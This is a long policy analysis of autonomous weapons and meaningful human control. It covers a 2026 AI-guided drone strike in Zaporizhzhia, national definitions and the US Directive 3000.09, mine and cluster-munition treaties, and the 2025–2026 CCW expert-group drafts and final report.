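On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. They were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

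Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and others used against the city. Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six in the group sent radio signals to its base. The drones also contained small commercial computers. According to Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), their software had been trained to recognise gas tanks and to navigate using images of the ground.

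The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they do not show that it chose its target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates would be just as silent. How the drone used its recognition software matters more. If it was searching for any gas tank in the area, it was selecting its target by sensor and was an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. If planners had chosen this petrol station and the software only helped the drone find it, people had selected the target.

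The Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose the target itself. They had the wreckage to examine, but they belong to one side of the war. Whether or not they are right, a gas tank is not a military objective by nature, so recognising its shape could not establish that it was a lawful target.

### Looser limits or greater precision?

The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they use them against. Loitering munitions and drones provide some evidence for this. Harpy searches for radars, but Azerbaijan used loitering munitions against a much wider range of targets in its 2020 war with Armenia, which lasted about six weeks. According to Bode and Watts, it seems to have attacked radars and missile launchers first, and later artillery, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas.

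Much of this evidence shows what drones hit without showing whether a person or the weapon chose the target. Azerbaijani operators may have picked many of the targets by video, in which case the ICRC would not count the weapons as autonomous in those strikes. The Zaporizhzhia attack is a stronger example if the Ukrainian experts are right, because sensors would have selected a target that is not inherently military, in a populated city.

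The ICRC also worries about swarms, whose combined behaviour may be hard to predict. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments with drones that coordinate among themselves. The six drones that flew together over Zaporizhzhia were not necessarily coordinating in this way.

The main argument for guided drones is that they can be more precise than artillery. An ordinary shell explodes where it lands, even if the target has moved and a family has arrived, while a drone can follow the target and its pilot can look for bystanders before locking on. CSIS's interviewees said autonomous navigation often reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, which could mean fewer stray explosions.

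This argument is plausible, but CSIS did not compare civilian harm from drones and artillery. It found that Ukraine uses small drones for precise attacks alongside artillery, not only as a replacement for it. Even at a success rate of 75%, 2,500 of every 10,000 drones would fail. Some would be shot down or crash harmlessly, but the success rate does not measure how many would hit something else.

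The comparison also depends on what an army would otherwise have done. If a drone replaces a barrage on a village, it probably puts fewer civilians at risk. Most artillery could not reach a van 200 km behind the front, so if a drone attacks one there, the alternative may have been no attack. Cheap, accurate drones can reduce the harm from each strike but also expose people to attack on roads that used to be out of range.

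A precise drone can still hit the wrong van. A pilot who has watched soldiers get into a van has a reason to attack it that a stored image of a van cannot provide. An army could show that its pilots choose targets based on what they have seen by keeping the video from the moment each pilot chose the target.

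## What governments have disclosed, and whether current practice is a sound standard

Since 2014, several governments have described their procedures for controlling their weapons, some at length. They have mostly withheld the results, which outsiders would need to judge whether the procedures work. Strike videos from the war in Ukraine have a similar gap. Armies on both sides publish many of them but choose which ones to release, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how often a pilot or a program picked the wrong vehicle.

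### Answers from Britain, Australia and the Netherlands

Of the things Article 36 asked of states in 2014, they found it easiest to reaffirm a principle and harder to explain how they control the weapons they already have. In 2019 the CCW's members agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. This is a weaker commitment than one to meaningful control, since a commander can be responsible for an attack she knew too little about.

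In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, Britain described human involvement at every stage of a weapon's life, from early research to the assessment after a strike. But British doctrine at the time called a machine "autonomous" only if it could understand higher-level intent. No weapon could do that, so Britain could deny having autonomous weapons even though its ships carried Phalanx. A House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from other countries' usage. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. That phrase does not specify how much involvement is appropriate in each context.

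Australia's 2019 working paper on its "system of control" comes closer to the kind of answer Article 36 wanted. It describes control in layers: the legal framework, design, testing and review, training, limits on use, orders and rules of engagement, and evaluation afterwards. Like Ekelhof's account of distributed control, it explains where in the process people can restrict a weapon. It describes the system in general, so it gives less information about the restrictions on any particular weapon.

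Layers of control also protect people only if each can catch mistakes the others miss. If engineers tested a seeker only on tanks, the lawyers who review it, the instructors who train people to use it and the commander who uses it may all rely on the same incomplete test.

The Dutch government adopted Article 36's term, "meaningful human control", after an advisory report recommended it in 2015. It places much of that control in the "wider loop", the decisions people make about targets, weapons and timing before a launch. It defines an autonomous weapon partly by the condition that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. A missile that searches with its own radar seems to meet that condition, so the Dutch position at least allows that a weapon could be both autonomous and under meaningful human control.

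### Directive 3000.09

In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that few states had guidelines on autonomy in weapons, and called the United States a notable exception. The American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

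This is a rule about design and does not require a person to approve each shot. A separate provision requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. None of the glossary's 17 entries explains what level of judgement is appropriate. American diplomats defended this omission in 2018, arguing that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation.

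The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the department intends to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The same missile can fall into either category, depending on how a crew uses it. The directive treats radar-guided missiles as semi-autonomous when a crew fires them at a particular column of tanks, using tactics that make it likely that nothing else will be in view when the seekers switch on. If the crew sends the same missiles to find any tank of a certain model, the use is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

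National definitions therefore sort the same weapons differently:

| Weapon and use | British doctrine in 2018 | Dutch definition | American directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, with a sailor who can stop it | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Radar-guided missile fired at a chosen column of tanks | Not autonomous | Arguably autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| The same missile sent to find any tank of one model | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

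So a government that reports on its "autonomous weapons" may leave out the ones another government worries about. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category without permission, but outsiders could not detect a change of category by looking at the weapon.

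Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before they enter service. The officials must verify, among other things, that the method of selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets, that operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. A weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

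These requirements cover much of what Article 36 asked about, but they set no limits in minutes or square kilometres. A weapon that searches a whole district for a day satisfies the rule on time and area if the commander intends it to do so. The directive also calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It fairly states that the lowest possible risk would mean never firing, but it doesn't specify what level is acceptable. It assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but sets none itself.

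The Pentagon exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target materiel. Semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, and some non-lethal weapons are also exempt. All of these still need ordinary testing and legal review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines.

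The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive is 24 pages long, up from 15. According to Breaking Defense, it added a flowchart, a working group and a set of ethical principles, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

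In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, so it could lead to looser or tighter rules. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, but nobody can do that during a four-second attack.

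Congress may add its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision in the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to revise every year than a directive.

### What stays secret

The Pentagon publishes its review procedure but does not disclose how it applies it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson saying the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials have ever rejected a weapon, or what evidence about non-targets they accepted.

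Manufacturers publish the search area of a shell like BONUS because buyers want to know it, but they do not publish how often it mistakes ordinary traffic for a target, which matters most for civilians. The United States has also become less open about physical effects, because the current edition of its manual on estimating civilian harm is classified.

Governments have a reason for some of this secrecy. If an army published the list of civilian vehicles that its munition mistakes for tanks, the enemy would learn which cheap vehicles work as decoys, and might park them among its tanks or near people's homes. A list of vehicles that the munition ignores would give the enemy ideas for disguising its tanks.

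But a government could disclose how it tested a weapon without disclosing the profile. It could publish how many kinds of civilian vehicle the testers used, in what terrain and weather, and whether anyone outside the programme checked the results. It could also publish its limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon may search in a given setting, though an enemy might learn something from those figures too.

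### From present weapons to future ones

Article 36 suggested in 2014 that states unable to explain how they control their existing weapons had little basis for claims about controlling future ones. The argument depends on three assumptions: a government's promise of control is credible only if it can say what the control consists of, its existing weapons are the best evidence of what that control is, and governments have not explained how they control those weapons.

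The last assumption is weaker than it was in 2014, because the American directive and the Australian paper explain much about how officials approve weapons and who is responsible for what. But they don't provide the evidence about targets and errors that Article 36 also wanted, so the argument now applies more to results than to procedures.

An army that does not explain how it controls a weapon may also be unwilling to explain rather than unable. Suppose an army tests a seeker on 1,000 civilian vehicles, finds that it accepts ten as targets, and keeps the figure secret. A commander who knows the figure has as much control as she would if the army had published it, but other governments cannot distinguish her army from one that never ran the test. Silence is therefore poor evidence that an army lacks control, but it also gives other governments no reason to believe that the army has control.

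Existing weapons are also an imperfect guide to future ones, because a new weapon could be easier to control than an old one. A drone that sends back video gives its operator more information than a sensor-fused shell does, and the directive requires data sources that staff can audit, which an older munition may not have. A government might therefore have a good explanation of how it controls its drones even if its explanation for its shells is poor.

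The reverse mistake, assuming that control over an existing weapon proves control over a new one, is more dangerous. A navy may be able to explain exactly how it controls a gun that shoots at missiles, but that does not show it could control a weapon that uses machine learning to look for vehicles in a town. Article 36's argument works best as a rule that puts the burden of proof on governments, which should have to show how they control existing weapons before others trust them with less restricted ones. Explaining that control is a reasonable first step, but governments still need separate evidence for each new weapon and setting.

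### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Diplomats might agree on the words and believe they had settled something, while each government carried on as before. By 2023 Horowitz had a practical interest in the question, because he directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior reviews.

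Article 36 replied that any other adjective would need defining too. "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" all leave open how much control is enough. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because the word expresses a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context.

The American experience supports this reply. The Pentagon has used "appropriate" since 2012, and its directive still does not define the appropriate level. But vagueness can still do harm even if the alternatives are equally vague. The directive at least sets specific duties, such as training operators and giving them a clear way to deactivate a weapon, and it names the officials who decide, which a treaty containing only the word "meaningful" would not do.

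In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, made an early attempt at a precise standard. It proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that this would outlaw weapons as old as the sling, because nobody can stop a stone after releasing it. They preferred Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information.

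Limiting the stricter standard to weapons that select their own targets would exempt the sling. It would still rule out a BONUS shell, even over empty desert, because no one can stop the shell after launch. A workable definition probably has to accept, in some settings, good information about the area in place of the ability to stop the weapon, which makes the definition harder to state in one sentence.

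### Is existing law enough?

Another objection is that commanders must already follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions whatever weapon they use. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet all these rules. Some people see meaningful human control only as a guide to complying with existing law, while others want it to be an additional requirement that could forbid a weapon whose use would otherwise be lawful.

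Article 36's position is somewhere in between. It regards human control as implicit in the law but wants states to make it explicit, because the law does not settle how much a commander must know about the place where a weapon will operate. Two commanders could each say they had assessed the same attack, even if one had watched the area for an hour and the other had looked at last week's map.

Open standards are common in law, and the rules on "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm have no figures either. Armies work out what these rules require through manuals, training and sometimes court cases. So an open standard does not by itself show that states need a new rule. But governments keep much of their practice with autonomous weapons secret, which makes it hard to develop a shared understanding of "enough information". Two governments could interpret the same rule very differently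 for years without knowing it.

Horowitz and Scharre also identify concerns that the existing rules may not fully address. A weapon might work lawfully until it malfunctions, and then there might be no one accountable for the targets it struck. It might also attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it, failing on a much larger scale than a single soldier could. A new rule could help by naming who must answer for a failure and limiting how many times a weapon can strike.

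States have not agreed on whether they need a binding rule to keep meaningful human control over weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that such a rule is difficult to agree on because it needs new diplomatic language and autonomy is militarily valuable, but that the strategic and ethical risks justify it. In September 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia raised doubts about the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

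### When practice is a poor guide

Horowitz and Scharre point out that at least 30 countries have supervised systems that can fire by themselves at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, and that such systems have existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality. They conclude that a definition of human control that ruled out these weapons would be impractical and unlikely to win support.

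But a long history of use does not prove that control is adequate. Armies also used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets. If a treaty had adopted their procedures as its standard a year earlier, it would have approved training that taught crews to trust the system too much.

Some current practice is also too new for anyone to have confidence in it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The United States now uses software like Maven in combat, but that does not show that the people reviewing its output have enough time.

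Even good practice may be sufficient only in the conditions where it developed. A ship's air-defence gun can rely on a narrow target profile and a fairly empty sky, and a sailor can switch it off. In a town, a weapon designed to target vehicles would detect hundreds of civilian ones, and a supervisor who could switch it off might be no better than the weapon at telling them from military vehicles.

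There is hardly any accepted practice that could be applied to weapons that target people. Governments mostly describe systems that attack objects, and a record of shooting down missiles does not show whether a sensor can recognise a soldier who is surrendering. Anti-personnel mines do target people, but the long experience with them is an argument against copying that practice.

### Evidence, minimum or model

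How much these objections matter depends on whether people use current practice as evidence of what armed forces can do, as the minimum level of control required, or as a model for new weapons.

| Objection | Practice as evidence of what is feasible | Practice as a minimum | Practice as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" is too vague | Hardly matters | Serious, because a minimum needs a definite level | Matters less if the procedures to copy are specific |
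| Existing law is enough | Does not apply | Questions the need for a separate minimum | Questions the need to make the model binding |
| Practice may be deficient | Minor, because stronger control may also be feasible | Serious, because the minimum may be too low | Most serious, because copying repeats the faults |
| Practice may not transfer | Serious outside the original setting | Each setting needs its own minimum | Serious, because the same procedure may work worse elsewhere |

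Current practice is good evidence of what is feasible. Sensor-fused munitions show that engineers can limit a weapon to a short search of a small area and make it self-destruct. The RAF bought a version of the Brimstone missile that a person could guide to a chosen target, which shows that armed forces may be able to add control when they want to. Armed forces could therefore exercise more control than they do now. Horowitz and Scharre's test can obscure this if negotiators use it to exempt every weapon in service from new limits, because some of those weapons might work nearly as well under tighter ones.

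Article 36 mainly wanted a minimum level of human control, so that control would not erode as sensors improved. But the level of control varies widely among existing weapons. A BONUS submunition searches for about four seconds, while a newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours. A rule that a weapon may search "no longer than existing weapons do" would be extremely strict or almost meaningless, depending on which weapon negotiators used as the benchmark.

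A minimum defined by current practice would also fall as practice loosened. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the 2026 presidential order puts the American directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time and ties it to changing technology. Regular revision helps a military keep its rules up to date, but it makes those rules harder to use as a fixed minimum. To keep the minimum from falling, states would have to write down the limits for each kind of weapon and setting, and agree that later practice does not change them.

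## How limits on weapons have been written into law and draft rules

States have written limits like these into treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Nobody picks the particular ship or person that sets off a mine, so states negotiating those treaties had to consider how long a weapon may stay active, where forces may use it, what may trigger it and how much damage it may do. The same questions now come up for autonomous weapons.

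### Four treaties on mines and submunitions

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the fighting ended. States responded with the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed its target.

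The hour starts when control ends, not when the crew lays the mine, presumably because a crew that stays nearby can see which ships are coming. The time limit also restricts the area the mine can reach, since a mine drifting at two knots travels less than 4 km in an hour but almost 90 km in a day.

The convention is weaker on anchored mines that stay in place. States must do their utmost to make these harmless after a limited time. They must also warn shipping about any danger zone they stop watching, but can delay the warning until military needs allow it. The convention's literal wording covers only mines that explode on contact, which leaves out the mines triggered by a ship's magnetism or sound that became common in the Second World War.

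The CCW's Amended Protocol II, which states adopted in 1996, regulates mines on land and sets numerical limits on failure rates. If an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

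These are design standards, and they do not protect a family that walks into the area on the fifth day. Mines that soldiers lay by hand must either meet the same standards or be kept inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor to keep civilians out, where they can stay live indefinitely. The protocol therefore lets an army skip the time limit if it controls the place well enough, a trade-off that Article 36's list of factors did not allow.

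The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether, so it sets no time limits on their use. It defines them as mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The treaty therefore allows a soldier watching a path to detonate a Claymore mine by hand, but not to connect the same mine to a tripwire.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that release many small explosives. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition if it meets five conditions:

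- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

BONUS, with two submunitions of about 6.5 kg each, falls within the exception, but the CBU-105 does not, because its ten canisters hold 40 warheads. The conditions limit how many explosions one munition can cause and how many live explosives it leaves behind. They do not limit the search area, and unlike the mine protocol, they set no maximum failure rate. They also don't require the "single target object" to be a lawful target, so a BONUS submunition that fires at a tractor still meets the treaty's requirement to detect and engage a single object.

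| Treaty | Time | Place | Target or trigger | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention, 1907 | One hour for drifting mines after control ends | Warnings about unwatched danger zones | May not mine enemy coasts solely to stop merchant ships | No limit on the explosive charge |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | 30 and 120 days, with failure rates | Fenced and monitored areas, as an alternative for hand-laid mines | May not direct mines at civilians | May not design mines to cause unnecessary suffering |
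| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | None needed | None needed | Bans mines that a person sets off | None needed |
| Cluster munitions exception, 2008 | Self-destruction and deactivation, with no deadline | None | One target object per submunition | Fewer than ten submunitions |

Each of the four treaties deals with features that inspectors can count or test, rather than relying on a general phrase like "meaningful human control". This was possible because the drafters already knew the weapons and the damage they did. Because the rules are tied to specific features, a weapon with a new trigger can fall outside them.

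### The states that left the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They all border Russia and cited the threat from it. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. ThePrint described recent European withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the March 2026 talks on autonomous weapons.

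The treaty lets members leave after six months' notice, but to keep governments from taking the weapon back once fighting starts, a withdrawal can't take effect while the departing state is at war. Ukraine was at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no clause on suspension.

This is some evidence that a total ban is fragile once members think they need the weapon. The evidence is limited because most members stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The five that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so their armies may use anti-personnel mines again, but only mines that switch themselves off or stay behind a guarded fence. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly combine a ban with limits on time and place, so that a state that abandoned the ban would still have to observe the limits.

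### What Article 36 and the ICRC would write

Article 36 has proposed a treaty covering every system that, after a person activates it, applies force when its sensors detect a match. The treaty would ban systems that target people and systems that nobody can meaningfully control. For all other systems it covers, states would have duties such as understanding what triggers the weapon and limiting where and for how long it operates.

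The scope is deliberately broad. A treaty that bans all autonomous weapons gives governments a strong reason to define the term so that it excludes their own weapons, as British doctrine did in 2018. But a navy can admit that its missile-defence gun is covered if that only means following some rules.

In August 2026, the ICRC put its proposal into treaty language as two additions to a draft report by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The first would prohibit states from developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is nearly the same wording as in the Mine Ban Treaty. It would also cover any system whose target profile represents people in another way, such as a drone that recognises them by camera. The second would restrict the remaining systems to targets that are military objectives by nature.

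Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC now gives two other reasons for the ban on targeting people. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use potentially lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of the weapons.

Restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature goes further than Article 36's duties. It would limit armies little when the targets are fixed. A bridge is not inherently military, so an autonomous weapon could not select it, but a person could still choose it and send a guided bomb to its coordinates. The rule would limit armies much more when the targets are moving vehicles. Armies carry a lot of supplies in ordinary lorries and pickups, and under the ICRC's rule a drone could not search a road for them by itself. Ukraine's campaign against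 supply convoys far behind the front suggests how much some armies would want to do this. That may be one reason why it has been hard to keep the restriction in the negotiators' drafts.

### The limits in the December 2025 draft

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so it was drafting the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

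The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), covers most of the controls that Article 36 had asked about in 2014. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and paragraph 7 of section III lists measures for providing it:

| Aspect of control | What states should do | What the wording leaves open |
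|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | Have a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Whether the assessment covers each strike |
| Target | Limit the types of target, and restrict use to "military objects" | Whether this means only objects that are inherently military |
| Time | Limit the duration | Any number of minutes or hours |
| Place | Limit the geographical scope, and keep to a "defined perimeter" | Any size |
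| Number of strikes | Limit the engagements the weapon can carry out autonomously | Any number |
| Changes during use | Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | What counts as significant |
| Stopping | Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Whether a person must be able to intervene |

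The limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements appear together, as ways of making the weapon's effects predictable. This is close to Article 36's reasoning but omits one of its four factors, the number of people and objects in the surroundings that match the profile. In the invented example with tanks and civilian vehicles, the traffic mattered as much as the sensor, and a limit on square kilometres doesn't control how much traffic is inside the area. The perimeter clause partly makes up for this omission, because its stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

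Paragraph 7 of the draft sets no numerical limits. A commander who lets a weapon search two square kilometres for ten minutes and strike one tank has limited its area, duration and engagements, but so has a commander who lets it search 400 square kilometres for a day and strike 50 vehicles. Under the mine protocol, an army's mines are unlawful if too many still work on day 121, but the draft provides no similar basis for finding the second commander's limits too loose.

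The "and/or" in the clause on stopping settles an old argument in favour of existing weapons. A BONUS submunition can't be called back, but it would comply because it destroys itself if it finds no target. It would have failed the stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2014.

Most of these measures are also only recommendations. The draft uses "it is prohibited" for a few rules that largely repeat existing law, and "States should" for the list in paragraph 7. It also does not ban weapons that target people. The phrase "military objects" might have excluded them by implication, but that would be a weak basis for a prohibition.

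### A new definition

The GGE adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at the end of its session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari examines the report's definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 of the report describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can, without an operator's intervention, find, select and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

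In December the draft had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari thinks the change matters. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might still be "operating together". In a network of sensors and software, the parts that find, check and strike a target can also change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

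In den Bosch said the new words had the same meaning but avoided a term that delegations understood differently. If Sari is right, the wider definition could have the useful side effect that states might have to review software and sensors that are not weapons themselves but can feed into an autonomous one. Article 36 had asked for reviews of such combinations in 2017. But Sari notes that it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this effect.

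The definition must also distinguish a weapon that selects its own target from one that only finishes an attack on a target people have selected. Before the report's adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that he understood a "specific group of targets" to mean one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under this reading, a system still counts as autonomous if people set only a category and the system determines which objects in it to strike.

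The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction between a chosen column of tanks and any tank of a certain model. The RAF's salvo near Sebha would probably count as non-autonomous, because NATO had found that concentration of vehicles first. But in den Bosch also said that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A missile that can search for any tank has that capability even when its crew fires it at a particular column. He asked delegations to read the sentences together, which leaves a government some freedom to emphasise the one it prefers.

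### What the September report kept and removed

The ICRC considered the July draft strong enough to start negotiations from, even though it had lost its restriction on targets since December. It had also gained a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. The ICRC said states had to keep that requirement, among other provisions, but states removed it in September.

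Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what else disappeared in the last session. A Washington Post investigation, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, gives a similar account, which Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) summarises. Together with the official statements, these accounts allow a fairly full comparison:

| Provision | Before the final session | Final report | Result |
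|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that can't comply with IHL | Prohibited | Restrictions remain | Kept |
| Human control and judgement | Needed to comply with international law, in particular IHL | Needed to comply with IHL | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and engagements | In the December draft | Not among the reported deletions | Probably kept in some form |
| Changes to mission parameters | Not without human intervention | A paragraph on mission parameters remains | Kept, though governments read it differently |
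| Military objectives only | In the December draft, gone by July | Absent | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Added by July | Absent | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Absent | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References deleted | Removed |
| Human review, before a strike, of targets that AI has identified | In the draft | Absent | Removed |
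| Legal reviews of weapons | States should conduct them | Still included | Kept |

Losing predictability and reliability matters most for the kind of control Article 36 described, since predictable and reliable technology was the first of its four key elements. A defender of the final text could answer that a commander still has to anticipate a weapon's effects, which she can't do if it behaves erratically. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting later in September that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement helps the commander, but it gives an engineer or a weapons reviewer much less to test than a requirement that the targeting functions work reliably.

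Deleting design and development has a similar effect, because many controls have to be built in before rules about use apply. A commander can't shorten a weapon's search if its makers gave her no way to set the time, and she can't learn which civilian vehicles match its target profile if nobody tested any against it.

The clause on human review is harder to judge. If it required a person to check every target before each strike, it would have prohibited weapons from selecting targets on their own, and states that own such weapons were never likely to accept that. A narrower clause, covering only targets that software like Maven proposes to a headquarters, would have been compatible with existing weapons and would have addressed a real problem in the wars in Gaza and Iran.

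According to the Post, as relayed by Xinhua, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the cuts on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. Austria broadly confirmed this in public, telling the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced "fundamental changes" at the last minute. The session ran so late that in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that let the group formally adopt its report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

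Several of the deleted provisions resemble requirements in the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States did not necessarily consider them unworkable. It may have objected to accepting them internationally, or wanted to keep its options open while it rewrote the directive. It had not published the new version by late September.

### Türkiye's reading of the text

Even the surviving provisions may not require anything new. Just before the adoption, Türkiye, whose manufacturer STM makes the Kargu-2, put its interpretation on the record. It said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. It read the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand.

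Türkiye added that "must" in the report reflects duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so in its view the paragraph on weapon reviews does not oblige it to follow the protocol's rule on such reviews. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

This is one government's interpretation, and it can't change what the others agreed to. But the way the GGE worked supports it. The mandate left open whether an instrument would be binding, and Türkiye said that qualifications in the report's recommendations were essential to its consent. The report is best understood as a record of the wording that 128 states could tolerate. Governments that already limit how long their weapons search can cite it as support, but others can still say they never promised to do the same.

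### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE had asked the CCW's review conference to endorse its elements and decide what to do next. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of the treaty's parties. JURIST reports that during the conference the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, including some that were only open to negotiations. Supporters were a majority by either count, but the CCW does not make decisions by majority vote.

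At the preparatory meeting, Russia had argued that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that nobody had given a convincing reason for preventive bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods". This position is close to the bare British pledge that Article 36 had criticised in 2013. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST.

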